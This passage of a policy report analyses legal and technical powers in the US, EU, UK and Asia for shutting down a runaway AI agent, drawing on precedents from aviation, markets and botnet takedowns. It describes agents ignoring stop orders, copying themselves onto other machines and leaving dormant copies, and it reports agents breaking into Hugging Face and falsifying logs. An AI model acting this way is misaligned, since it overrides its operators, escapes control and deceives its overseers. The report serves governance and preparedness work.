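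None of these agencies could give orders to the electricity company at (c) about its scheduling. They would matter if the agent also managed the pipelines or trains that brought the company's fuel.

The best-known recent stop of this kind involved the Boeing 737 MAX. Its flight-control software, which was ordinary automation and not AI, pushed the nose down when a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. Pilots could not overrule it in time on a Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, or on an Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

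The FAA had the power to ground the aircraft after the first crash. It estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the fault. The agency instead reminded pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft within a day and European regulators followed. On 12 March the FAA still saw no basis for a grounding order. It issued one on 13 March, when satellite data and wreckage linked the two crashes.

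The other regulators had acted because the crashes were similar, while the FAA waited for evidence of a common cause. Officials dealing with an AI agent would face the same choice, and waiting could do more harm because an agent may spread or do further damage in the meantime. In January 2024 the FAA moved faster, grounding 171 aircraft the day after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight.

The 2019 order let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing but barred them from taking off again. Airlines could get permits to fly aircraft without passengers to a place for repair or storage. The FAA lifted the order 20 months later, in November 2020, once Boeing had changed the software and the agency had set requirements for pilot training and for checks on each aircraft. Other countries made their own decisions, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with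 the MAX until January 2023.

An order against an AI agent could copy this structure by providing a safe way to finish work in progress, permitting limited repair work, and setting conditions for the agent's return. It would be harder to enforce, partly because an AI model in the United States doesn't need a certificate like the one an airliner must have before it may carry passengers. Officials also may not know where all the model's copies are, whereas regulators know who operates each airliner, and a grounded aircraft stays parked. The electricity company may have no substitute for the agent, while the airlines could use other aircraft.

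### Halting the stock market

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can suspend trading in a single security for up to 10 business days when the public interest and the protection of investors require it. It can halt trading on a whole exchange for up to 90 days if it notifies the President and he does not object. It can also issue emergency orders during a major market disturbance. These powers depend on the state of the market, so the SEC could use them whether a criminal, a defect or an AI agent had caused the trouble.

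In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the SEC cannot suspend trading in a security for successive 10-day periods on the same facts. A suspension also stops every investor from trading that security, and it leaves the AI agent running.

Officials would usually be too slow to stop the trades themselves. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the market, and the firm lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. Its engineers made the losses worse by removing new code from the servers where it was working correctly. Brokers must have controls that block orders beyond set limits, a rule that already applied to Knight at the time. Exchanges also pause trading automatically when prices fall far enough. Gruetzemacher takes market halts as a model for responding to accidental loss of control, because they are automatic, ready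 in advance and quick to reset. Halts suit markets better than power grids, because a pause in trading is usually safe, while a grid has to balance supply and demand continuously.

The SEC could suspend trading in the shares of the company at (c), but that would not affect its power plants. If the agent also traded electricity, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission would normally regulate that trading.

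### What states can order

State emergency laws are often broader than federal ones. California's covers "extreme peril" to people or property, and its list of examples includes cyberterrorism and a sudden energy shortage and ends with "other conditions". After declaring an emergency, the governor can use all of the state's police power (its general authority to protect health and safety) and can commandeer private property if the state pays for it. Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, lets its governor control the use of goods, services and resources in an emergency.

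A governor could plausibly use such laws to make the electricity company disconnect the agent, or to make a data centre inside the state shut down its machines and generators. Governors have given orders to private companies before, closing thousands of businesses in 2020 during the COVID-19 pandemic. Cyber emergencies have so far led to milder measures. When ransomware hit Colorado's transportation department in 2018, the governor declared a disaster emergency and called in the National Guard.

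A state order does not bind servers in another state, and valid federal law overrides it. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which covers reliability standards, lets states act to protect the safety and reliability of their electricity service as long as they do not contradict a federal reliability standard. An order to disconnect one agent would not necessarily contradict a standard. An order for the whole company to stop generating electricity might, and it would cause a blackout even though the agent had not caused one.

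Some states also weakened their governors' emergency powers after the pandemic. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down one of the emergency laws its governor had relied on, and Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. In such states, a governor who acted against an AI system might soon need the legislature's support.

A state legislature can pass a law that creates a shutdown power, or extend or end an emergency that the governor has declared. Many legislatures sit for only part of the year, so they are poorly placed to act in the first hours. Thirty-five state constitutions also contain Cold War provisions that give legislatures special powers to keep the government working after a catastrophe. The federal template referred to enemy attack, and courts have rarely interpreted the provisions. A legislature using one against an AI system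 with no enemy behind it would face much the same difficulty as a President relying on the words "malicious act".

### Last-resort options

A system that had spread around the world would be beyond the reach of all these powers. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) asked what the United States could do alone and quickly if such a system posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. He considered three options and left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre.

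The most destructive option would be to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth to damage the electronics below with an electromagnetic pulse. Covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. The effect on computers is very uncertain, because ordinary buildings weaken the pulse and large data centres may be especially well protected. Damage to power grids could cripple the response, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable.

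Shutting down the internet would be less violent but very hard, because the network has no central switch and can route traffic around damage. Governments could try to disrupt the systems that direct traffic or translate website names into numerical addresses, or disconnect major exchange points and undersea cables. Vermeer thinks the naming system might be the easiest target, since American organisations run most of its central servers. But stored copies of the addresses would keep much of it working for about a day, and a capable AI system might not need names at all. A shutdown would also disrupt finance, public safety and other essential services. At best, it would contain the AI system, which people would then have to remove without using the internet to coordinate.

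The remaining option is to release other AI tools, either to find and delete the rogue system or to use up the computing power it needs. Vermeer considers this more likely to work, but nobody has built tools for this purpose. A program strong enough to defeat the rogue system might also be hard to control.

He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning together in advance. The analysis is preliminary, and much of his pessimism about an internet shutdown comes from assuming an exceptionally capable AI agent. A less resourceful agent might be unable to operate online without the domain name system. Shutting it down would cause severe disruption for everyone else in either case, which would be harder to justify against a weaker agent.

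Section 606 would let the President close wire facilities in the United States during a war or threat of war, but it gives him no power over network operators abroad. Even after a successful shutdown, officials would have to decide when to restore power and communications. Gruetzemacher warns that a system working against its operators might leave dormant copies on scattered devices, ready to restart when power and networks return.

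## Copies on other people's computers and in other countries

Suppose the developer in the example case cooperates fully. It shuts down its own servers, the cloud operator disconnects the rented machines, and the electricity company schedules its plants by hand. Copies of the model may still be running on computers whose owners have received no order and may not know that anything is wrong.

The developer may not break into those computers to delete its model, even if a thief put the model there, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorised access a crime. The Act exempts lawfully authorised work by law enforcement agencies, so they would have to delete it. The closest precedents are several operations in which the FBI removed malicious software from private computers without asking the owners first.

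### Warrants for remote searches

Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure governs federal search warrants. Until 2016, a judge could generally approve a search only within the judge's own district, one of 94 in the country. In 2015, the FBI used a single warrant from a judge in Virginia to identify visitors to Playpen, a website for child abuse images, wherever their computers were. Several courts later held that the judge had no authority to approve searches of computers outside the judge's district.

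Since December 2016, judges have been able to approve remote access to computers outside their district if someone has used technical means to hide where a computer is, or if the FBI is investigating hacking that has damaged computers in five or more districts. In both cases, officials must show probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime, stolen property, or something used or intended for use in a crime.

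A thief's copy of the weights would easily meet that test because it is stolen property. The legal basis is weaker if the agent copied itself to other machines with nobody directing it, because the hacking offence requires a person who acts knowingly or intentionally. In the first days, officials could honestly say they were investigating a break-in, and a judge would probably accept that. The argument would fail once the developer's engineers showed that no person was involved. Officials also could not get a warrant against someone who had obtained the weights lawfully and was committing no crime with them.

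Remote access is mainly useful when officials can reach a computer over the internet but cannot visit it. If they know that a copy is in a particular American data centre and have evidence of a crime, they can seize the machine with an ordinary warrant.

### How the FBI removed malicious code

In early 2021 hackers broke into thousands of servers that ran Microsoft's email software, Exchange. They left behind web shells, small programs that let them send the servers more commands. Microsoft disclosed the flaws the hackers had used on 2 March, and many owners cleaned their machines, but hundreds did not. On 9 April, more than five weeks after the disclosure, a judge in Houston issued a warrant to the FBI, which knew where each remaining shell was and had the password. Agents copied each shell as evidence and then sent a command through it that made the server delete it. They told the owners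 afterwards. The operation did not repair the flaws or remove other malicious software.

The FBI later used similar methods against botnets, networks of infected computers that take commands from a common source. In August 2023, the FBI and foreign partners took over the servers behind a botnet called Qakbot and used them to send an uninstaller to infected computers. They had identified more than 700,000 infected computers, about 200,000 of them in the United States.

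Another operation, against software called PlugX, used a self-delete command that the hackers had built into it. In September 2023, a French security company, Sekoia, gained control of the internet address that infected computers contacted. The FBI obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024, and by January 2025 it had removed the software from about 4,200 American computers.

In each case the malicious software accepted commands from outside, and investigators had learned how to send them. Model weights are only a file, so they can't accept commands. The program that runs the agent might accept them, for instance if it still fetches updates from the developer, but a competent thief would remove that function. Officials could send the agent a message telling it to stop, although in the example case it has already ignored one. Otherwise they would have to find a different way into each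 machine, with a greater risk of damaging something else on it.

### Domain names and the Conficker worm

Officials and companies can also cut malicious software off from the people controlling it. In February 2010 Microsoft sued the unknown operators of a botnet called Waledac. A federal court in Virginia ordered the company that runs the .com registry to deactivate 277 domain names before the operators knew about the case. The court took a day to issue the order, but Microsoft had spent months finding the names.

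The Justice Department went further in April 2011 against Coreflood, a botnet used for fraud. Under a civil court order, it replaced the control servers with its own, which sent infected computers in the United States a command to stop running the program. The program started again whenever a computer restarted, so the new servers had to keep sending the command.

Conficker, a worm that began spreading between Windows computers in November 2008, was harder to cut off. Each day it calculated a new list of domain names and tried to contact its controllers through them. Security researchers worked out the formula and could predict the names. By February 2009, Microsoft, other companies and the bodies that run the domain name system had formed a voluntary coalition to register or block the names first. Its creators responded with a version that could generate 50,000 names a day under more than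 100 national and other domains. The coalition then persuaded registries around the world to help.

The coalition largely kept the worm's creators from using the domains to control it, although the creators reached some machines by another route. The coalition had no power to clean anyone's computer, and millions were still infected years later.

That result would be much less useful against an AI agent. Infected computers in a botnet do little new without instructions, but an agent can keep choosing its own next steps on any machine that holds both its weights and its program. Blocking a domain would stop the agent only if its program depended on a model or service at that address. The more useful lesson from Conficker is that companies in many countries can act together without a court order if someone can tell them exactly what to block.

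### Finding the machines

In all these operations, investigators had to know what to look for. In some respects, a large model is easier to spot than a web shell. Its weights can be hundreds of gigabytes, so copying them may leave a trace in network records, and running them at a useful speed takes specialised chips. A cloud operator could search for customers who had recently rented enough of those chips. If the copy used the developer's credentials, login records would show the internet address it connected from.

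The address may belong only to a relay, however, and the machine behind it could be elsewhere. The owner may have encrypted the weights, or altered them so that they no longer match the developer's file. A dormant copy sends no traffic at all. In the July 2026 attack, Hugging Face shut the intruders out without knowing where they came from. OpenAI did not establish that its own agents were responsible until four days later, as Perez recounts. Hugging Face could protect its own systems without that knowledge, but nobody could have found other machines the agents were running on without it. The agents also falsified logs to try to hide what they had done, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

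Better records of where the chips are would narrow the search. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors, or to inspecting data centres. They give a low readiness rating to chips that report their own location. Even complete records would show only where a large model could run, because a small model can run on an ordinary computer.

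### Weights that anyone can download

There is no realistic way to find every copy if the developer has published the weights. An order to the developer could stop its own service and prevent new releases, but it would not affect copies that other people had already downloaded. The developer cannot change the safeguards on those copies or identify who has them. If Fable 5 had been an open model in June 2026, the Commerce Department's letter could not have taken it out of use.

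Officials could ask websites that host the weights to take them down. This would slow new downloads, but Meta's experience with its LLaMA model suggests it would not stop the weights from spreading. Meta gave the weights to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the weights kept circulating. A compulsory takedown would also raise a free-speech objection, since the government would be suppressing something already public.

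An order to cloud operators would have more effect, because most people cannot run the largest models at home. It would have to describe the model well enough for operators to recognise it, and it would also stop harmless uses. In the example case, the fault may lie in the program around the model or in a hidden instruction, so thousands of other copies could be working normally. Officials would need evidence that the weights themselves were dangerous before trying to stop every copy.

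Prevention is more promising. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to limiting the release of dangerous models, but a limit helps only if it is in place before a model is published. They also discuss making models run only on particular hardware, so that a leaked copy would be of little use, but they rate this method as low in readiness. Open release also has a benefit in an emergency, because outside researchers can look for the cause of a failure without waiting for the developer.

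### A server abroad

At location (d), a copy is running on a machine in another country. International law generally forbids a government from enforcing its own law on another state's territory without that state's consent. When the Justice Department proposed the 2016 change to Rule 41, it said that the rule would not authorise searches of computers in foreign countries. If the machine is rented from an American cloud operator, an American court hearing a valid claim could order the operator to disconnect it. Such an order would not work against a foreign host with no American business.

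The formal alternative is mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to use its legal powers. American prosecutors would send the request through the Justice Department to a central office in the other country. Officials there would check that it complied with the treaty and their own law, then pass it to a prosecutor or court. In 2013 a presidential review group found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests from abroad. Urgent cases can move faster. However, the system is meant for gathering evidence of crimes, and the agent's behaviour may involve no crime.

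Countries that have joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime run 24-hour contact points and can quickly order a company to preserve data. A preservation order would save evidence but would not necessarily stop the agent. China and Russia have not joined the convention.

A direct request to the host could succeed within hours. Hosting contracts commonly let the host suspend a customer whose machine is attacking others, and national cyber response teams already pass such requests to one another. The host would still need convincing evidence, since its customer might sue. It might also refuse because it wants to keep the model, which could be worth a lot of money.

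If the host refuses or does not answer, American officials could consider breaking into the machine. Gruetzemacher observes that dealing with a system established in several countries will require either coordination or violating other states' sovereignty. Governments have acted without each country's agreement before. In 2019 French police took over a server in France that controlled a botnet called Retadup and used it to remove the botnet's malware from more than 850,000 computers, most of them in Latin America. The computers' owners benefited, and no serious diplomatic dispute followed.

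Russia reacted differently to an earlier American operation. In 2000 FBI agents lured two Russian hackers to Seattle, recorded their passwords and used them to copy files from servers in Russia. An American judge accepted the evidence. Russian authorities later opened a criminal hacking case against one of the agents.

The argument for acting without consent is that a copy may spread during negotiations, and that deleting one program could do far less harm than leaving it alone. Governments also disagree about the law. Britain says that sovereignty is not a separate rule that every remote intrusion breaks, while France takes a stricter view. A government that did break a rule could plead necessity, which excuses an act that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. A state that contributed to the danger cannot use this plea, and a foreign government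 might say that the United States contributed by failing to supervise the developer.

The practical arguments against it are also strong. Officials might damage the wrong machine, and the other country might mistake the operation for an attack. If the United States claimed a right to delete dangerous programs abroad, other governments could claim the same right over servers in Virginia. In the example case, where the damage is still small and nobody has asked the host for help, acting without consent would be very hard to justify. It would be much easier to justify if the copy were disabling hospitals and the host country had ignored repeated warnings. A warning also has legal weight, because a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state.

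### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a way of giving such warnings. They had just held their first dialogue on AI, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day in nearly the same words, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), though the White House used "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

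The channel was still a plan in mid-November. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the dialogue for the United States, said the two countries were establishing it so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

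The Taiwanese newspaper UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next dialogue. As of early December, neither government appears to have published an outcome or announced that the channel was working. Trump and Xi discussed AI in China in November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

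Relations were also tense. On 4 December China warned against a "technological iron curtain" after new US restrictions on AI chips, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. But the two leaders were due to meet again within days, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

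Experts who spoke to VOA about the channel differed somewhat on what should trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would cover the example case if the copy at (d) had broken into Chinese computers, but Chan's would not cover it until the damage grew. Triolo added that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, because it cannot warn the other about incidents it does not know of.

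If the server at (d) were in China, a working channel would give American officials someone to call, but China would have no duty to switch the machine off. To get help finding the copy, the United States might have to reveal the location of an advanced American model, and Chinese officials could keep the weights after stopping the agent. American officials might accept that risk if the copy was already spreading. They would find it much harder to accept if the agent had so far done little damage, and they might delay the call while the copy was still on a single machine.

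## Shutdown powers in Europe, the United Kingdom and Asia

Few governments have given anyone the power to stop a running AI system. Perez surveyed forty AI-specific instruments, including statutes, technical standards and company policies, and found a binding requirement to stop something in only seven. Six of the seven are from Europe or Asia: the European Union's AI Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two South Korean acts and a Vietnamese law.

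Even seven is a generous count, because only the EU's Act, Vietnam's law and the older of the Korean acts provide for halting a system in operation. The American law, California's AI Transparency Act, is included because it requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered a system so that it no longer labels its output as AI-generated, but the system keeps running for everyone else. None of the forty covers the servers a system runs on, the processors or the power supply.

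The survey leaves out general emergency laws, which would matter most in Britain and China. The table includes them alongside the main AI-specific powers.

| Place | Who can order a stop | When | What must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI systems | National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules | The system presents a risk and, in most cases, breaks the AI Act | Supply of the system, and sometimes its use |
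| EU, general-purpose models | European Commission | When "necessary and appropriate" | Supply of the model |
| United Kingdom | Ministers, through emergency regulations | An emergency threatens serious damage and existing law may be inadequate | Whatever the regulations specify |
| South Korea | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The system or service |
| Vietnam | The responsible state agencies | A serious incident | The system |
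| China, AI rules | Internet regulators and other departments | A breach that is serious or that the company refuses to correct | The service to the public |
| China, emergency law | Governments handling an emergency | An accident, disaster or similar event | Sites, equipment and business activities |

### The EU's stop button and the duty to suspend

Most of the AI Act's requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, credit decisions and parts of critical infrastructure. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider, usually the developer, to build these systems so that a human overseer can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The organisation that uses the system appoints the overseer, and no public authority can use this procedure itself or order the overseer to use it.

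Article 26(5) also requires a deployer to suspend its use of a high-risk system, and to inform the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to consider that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed. Perez objects that the deployer decides for itself whether it has such a reason. A company that depends on the system will be inclined to decide that it does not. One deployer's suspension also leaves the system running for every other customer.

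If the electricity company in the example case were European, it might not be covered by either article. The Act treats AI in the electricity supply as high-risk when it is a "safety component", and its preamble describes these components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function. An agent that schedules power plants helps to run the supply and was not installed to protect it, so it may not count as a safety component.

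### What European authorities can order

Articles 79 to 83 give powers to national market surveillance authorities. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a system both risky and in breach of the Act must give the company no more than 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority can itself ban or recall the system only if the company has not done enough by then. EU product law also normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before such an order, although an authority can skip this step in urgent cases.

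Article 82 is better suited to a loss-of-control event because it covers high-risk systems that are dangerous even though they comply with the Act. An agent can ignore an instruction even if its developer met every legal requirement. However, a stop under Article 82 might apply in only one country. When the EU upholds a national measure against a system that breaks the Act, every member state must restrict that system, but under Article 82 the Commission decides whether the national measure was justified and may propose other measures. Article 83 covers formal failings, such as a missing conformity mark.

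The Commission has a separate power over general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and underlie most AI agents. Article 93(1)(c) lets it request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also promise to restrict or withdraw a model if they themselves judge its systemic risks, including loss of control, to be unacceptable.

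### Why withdrawing a model may not stop it

European product law developed around goods such as toys and machines, where a withdrawal stops further supply and a recall gets back products already sold. Under the AI Act, withdrawing an AI system still means preventing further supply, but recalling it can also mean taking it out of service or disabling its use. The Act's definition of recall covers systems but does not mention models, so it is unclear what a provider would have to do if the Commission asked it to recall a model.

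If the Commission ordered the developer in the example case to withdraw its model, European customers would lose access. But as with the American export controls, the developer could obey the order in full while the agent kept running at (a).

The Act does not require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped. Perez describes its arrangements as a chain of notifications, in which deployers inform providers and providers inform distributors, without a matching sequence for taking action. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, generally replaces the original developer as the provider and takes on the duty to act. The developer must still give the new provider reasonable technical access, but that help is mainly for certifying the system. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the new provider may be legally responsible for disabling a system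 that only the developer can switch off.

Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to companies that sell into the EU wherever they are established. But the law firm WBD, in *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, questions how a national order would work against an AI system hosted outside the EU that causes harm inside it. A large developer would probably comply to protect its European business, but a foreign host with no European customers would have little reason to comply.

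### What applies after the 2026 Omnibus

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027. These systems include AI in critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. For AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

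Therefore, neither the stop button requirement nor the deployer's duty to suspend is in force yet. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt until their design changes significantly, so an agent on sale today could go years without being legally required to have a stop button.

The national authorities' powers have applied since 2 August 2026, but the authorities have little to enforce. Article 79 depends on a breach of the Act, and for now the main rules an AI system can breach are the bans on certain practices and the transparency rules. An agent that merely ignored an instruction to stop would probably violate neither. Article 82 also seems hard to use, because it assumes that a system complies with duties that have not started.

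The Commission's power over general-purpose models took effect on the same day in August, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Omnibus expands the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. As of December 2026, the power over a model's availability is therefore the most usable European power.

### Emergency regulations in the United Kingdom

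Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, but ministers could quickly create a shutdown power under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Part 2 lets the government make emergency regulations. These can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including confiscating or destroying property and banning specified activities. The King normally makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the King would cause serious delay.

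The Act defines an emergency mainly by its effects. An event qualifies if it threatens serious damage to human welfare, for instance by endangering lives or disrupting the supply of energy, money or communications. No attacker is necessary, so ministers would not have to decide whether an AI agent can act maliciously, as an American President using the grid emergency power would. Ministers must also be satisfied that the emergency has happened or is about to, that the regulations are necessary and urgent, and that existing laws might be too slow or ineffective. The last condition would be easy to meet because there is no AI shutdown law.

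These regulations could cover every site of interruption. They could tell a developer to end a process, a cloud operator to disconnect machines or a utility to cut power to a building. Parliament therefore attached strict safeguards:

- The regulations must be proportionate, and they cannot amend the Human Rights Act or ban strikes.
- Ministers must put them before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them.
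- They expire after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones if the conditions still hold.
- Courts can review them and strike them down.

It is unclear whether the agent in the example case would meet the definition. Its presence in an electricity company could threaten the supply of energy, but if it were running only on its developer's servers and had done little damage, ministers would struggle to identify imminent serious harm. They would also have to draft the regulations during the event, with no precedent for an AI system. Even during the COVID-19 pandemic, the government relied on public health law and a new statute instead of these powers. The maximum penalty for disobeying the regulations, three months in prison or a magistrates' court fine, is also light for a large company.

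WBD notes that Britain's export controls could cover AI technology but would not directly prevent a British company from using British technology at home. American officials face much the same limit.

### The Sobel amendment

In 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed a dedicated shutdown power as an amendment to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), which would regulate data centres as essential services. The campaign group ControlAI worked on the amendment with him, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. By 3 June, eleven other MPs had signed it, from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, as well as independents.

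The amendment's text, which appears in UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would not itself let anyone switch off a machine. It would allow ministers to make regulations, and those regulations could then authorise the Secretary of State to order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system in one. The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that:

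- an important network or information system had suffered a security or operational compromise;
- an AI system had caused or contributed to it, "whether through autonomous or non-autonomous means"; and
- the compromise carried a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, severe harm to human life on a large scale, or significant damage to national security.

Under this trigger, ministers would not have to find the cause in the first hours, because the same power would cover a defect, an intruder and an agent with a goal of its own. They could also act before a likely catastrophe happens. They could not yet use the power in the example case, unless the agent's role at the electricity company made a large blackout reasonably likely.

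The amendment would also require data centre operators to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular exercises. The Secretary of State would have to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days. Before reopening, operators would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. The June order against Anthropic contained no public conditions of this kind.

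The amendment's drafting would weaken the power because it covers AI systems only if they are available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services. It would not cover a model still being tested inside its developer's own data centre, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested.

The amendment's other weakness is enforcement. It makes it an offence for an operator to breach the requirements on equipment, communication and exercises. Officials can close premises and turn off systems themselves when they reasonably believe that someone is committing, has committed or may be about to commit this offence. But the text does not expressly make it an offence to refuse the shutdown order. If an operator met the other requirements but refused to shut down, officials might lack a clear basis for using these powers.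 Ministers could close this gap by adding a duty to obey, since the list of requirements is open-ended. The operator's express right to go to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or award compensation, also arises only when officials use these enforcement powers.

Even a better-drafted version would only reach data centres in Britain. It would not cover an American model that British hospitals used but that ran in Virginia, although ministers could order British organisations to disconnect from it.

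The Bill that the House of Commons passed does not include the amendment. MPs debated it with other proposals on 16 June, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), but Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists votes on only three other proposals, all of which failed. The Bill then went to the House of Lords, where UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows members still proposing changes in late August.

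Part 4 of the Bill would give the Secretary of State a narrower power to direct regulated organisations for national security purposes. The minister might use it to make a data centre disconnect a dangerous agent, but would first have to show that the agent threatened national security even with no hostile state behind it.

### South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea has had something close to an AI shutdown power since 2020. Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The power applies to a system in operation, and officials do not have to prove a breach of the law or a hostile attack.

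The trigger also requires a danger to somebody's life or health, so an agent that was only emptying bank accounts or deleting records would not meet it. In the example case, officials would have to argue that an electricity failure was imminent and could injure people, perhaps because hospitals depended on the supply.

A bigger weakness is that nobody has to build the shutdown function. The Minister of Science and ICT may publish standards for it and recommend that companies adopt them, but companies can decline. A developer that received a request could answer that its system had no such function, and might argue that this was good cause. Perez also criticises the lack of a lead agency. Two ministries could send different requests to different companies and might not know which company could stop the system.

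Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, is of little help in an emergency. Operators must manage risks and respond to safety accidents, and the minister can order a company to end a violation of these duties, with a fine if it refuses. But the order follows an investigation, so it is poorly suited to the first hours of an emergency. The Act mentions the older emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

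Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, divides responsibilities more clearly. When a serious incident occurs, Article 12 requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall the system promptly and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help to resolve it. State agencies can themselves require a temporary suspension or recall "when necessary", whereas European authorities generally have to wait until the company fails to act under Article 79. Perez considers this the most complete allocation of responsibilities among the national instruments he surveyed.

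Article 12 applies only after a serious incident, however, so it might not cover an agent that ignored its operators but harmed nobody. Vietnamese officials can act earlier against systems that were already running when the law took effect. These systems have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the authorities can have a system suspended or shut down if it poses a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred. Vietnam's emergency law would be better if this power were permanent and covered every system.

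### China's service rules and emergency powers

China's AI-specific rules mainly deal with what companies offer to the public. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop producing and transmitting it. Regulators can also order the provider to suspend the service. Where no other law sets the penalty, they can do this only if the breach is serious or the provider refuses to correct it. A suspension protects the public from the service's output but does not require the provider to turn off the model. The measures do not apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

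A second set of rules, for AI services that imitate human personalities and relationships, took effect in July 2026. Article 24 requires a provider that discovers a major security threat in its service to limit the service's functions or stop offering it, and to keep the relevant records. The duty to keep records is unusual, and investigators would need them to work out why an agent had ignored its operators. The highest fine under the rules is 200,000 yuan (roughly $28,000), which is too small to matter much to a large developer, but regulators can also order the provider to stop the service.

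China's general emergency law, the Emergency Response Law, is a much stronger basis for stopping an AI system. It lets governments handling an accident or disaster close sites, restrict the use of equipment and suspend business activities that could make the harm worse. If an AI agent disrupted a power grid, officials could plausibly treat the disruption as an accident and order the data centre to stop, without showing that anyone had attacked the grid. The Cybersecurity Law also allows temporary restrictions on network communications in particular areas during major security incidents, with the State Council's approval. The authorities showed that they could carry out such measures after riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, when they cut the region off from most of the internet for about ten months.

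China's powers have fewer outside checks than Britain's emergency regulations. A Chinese developer would have little chance of persuading a court to block an order during an emergency. That would make a shutdown faster, but also harder to correct if it was unnecessary or badly designed.

China's Emergency Response Law divides the government's work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, monitoring and issuing warnings, responding, and rebuilding. In September 2025 the standards committee TC260 applied these phases to generative AI in guidelines for companies. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

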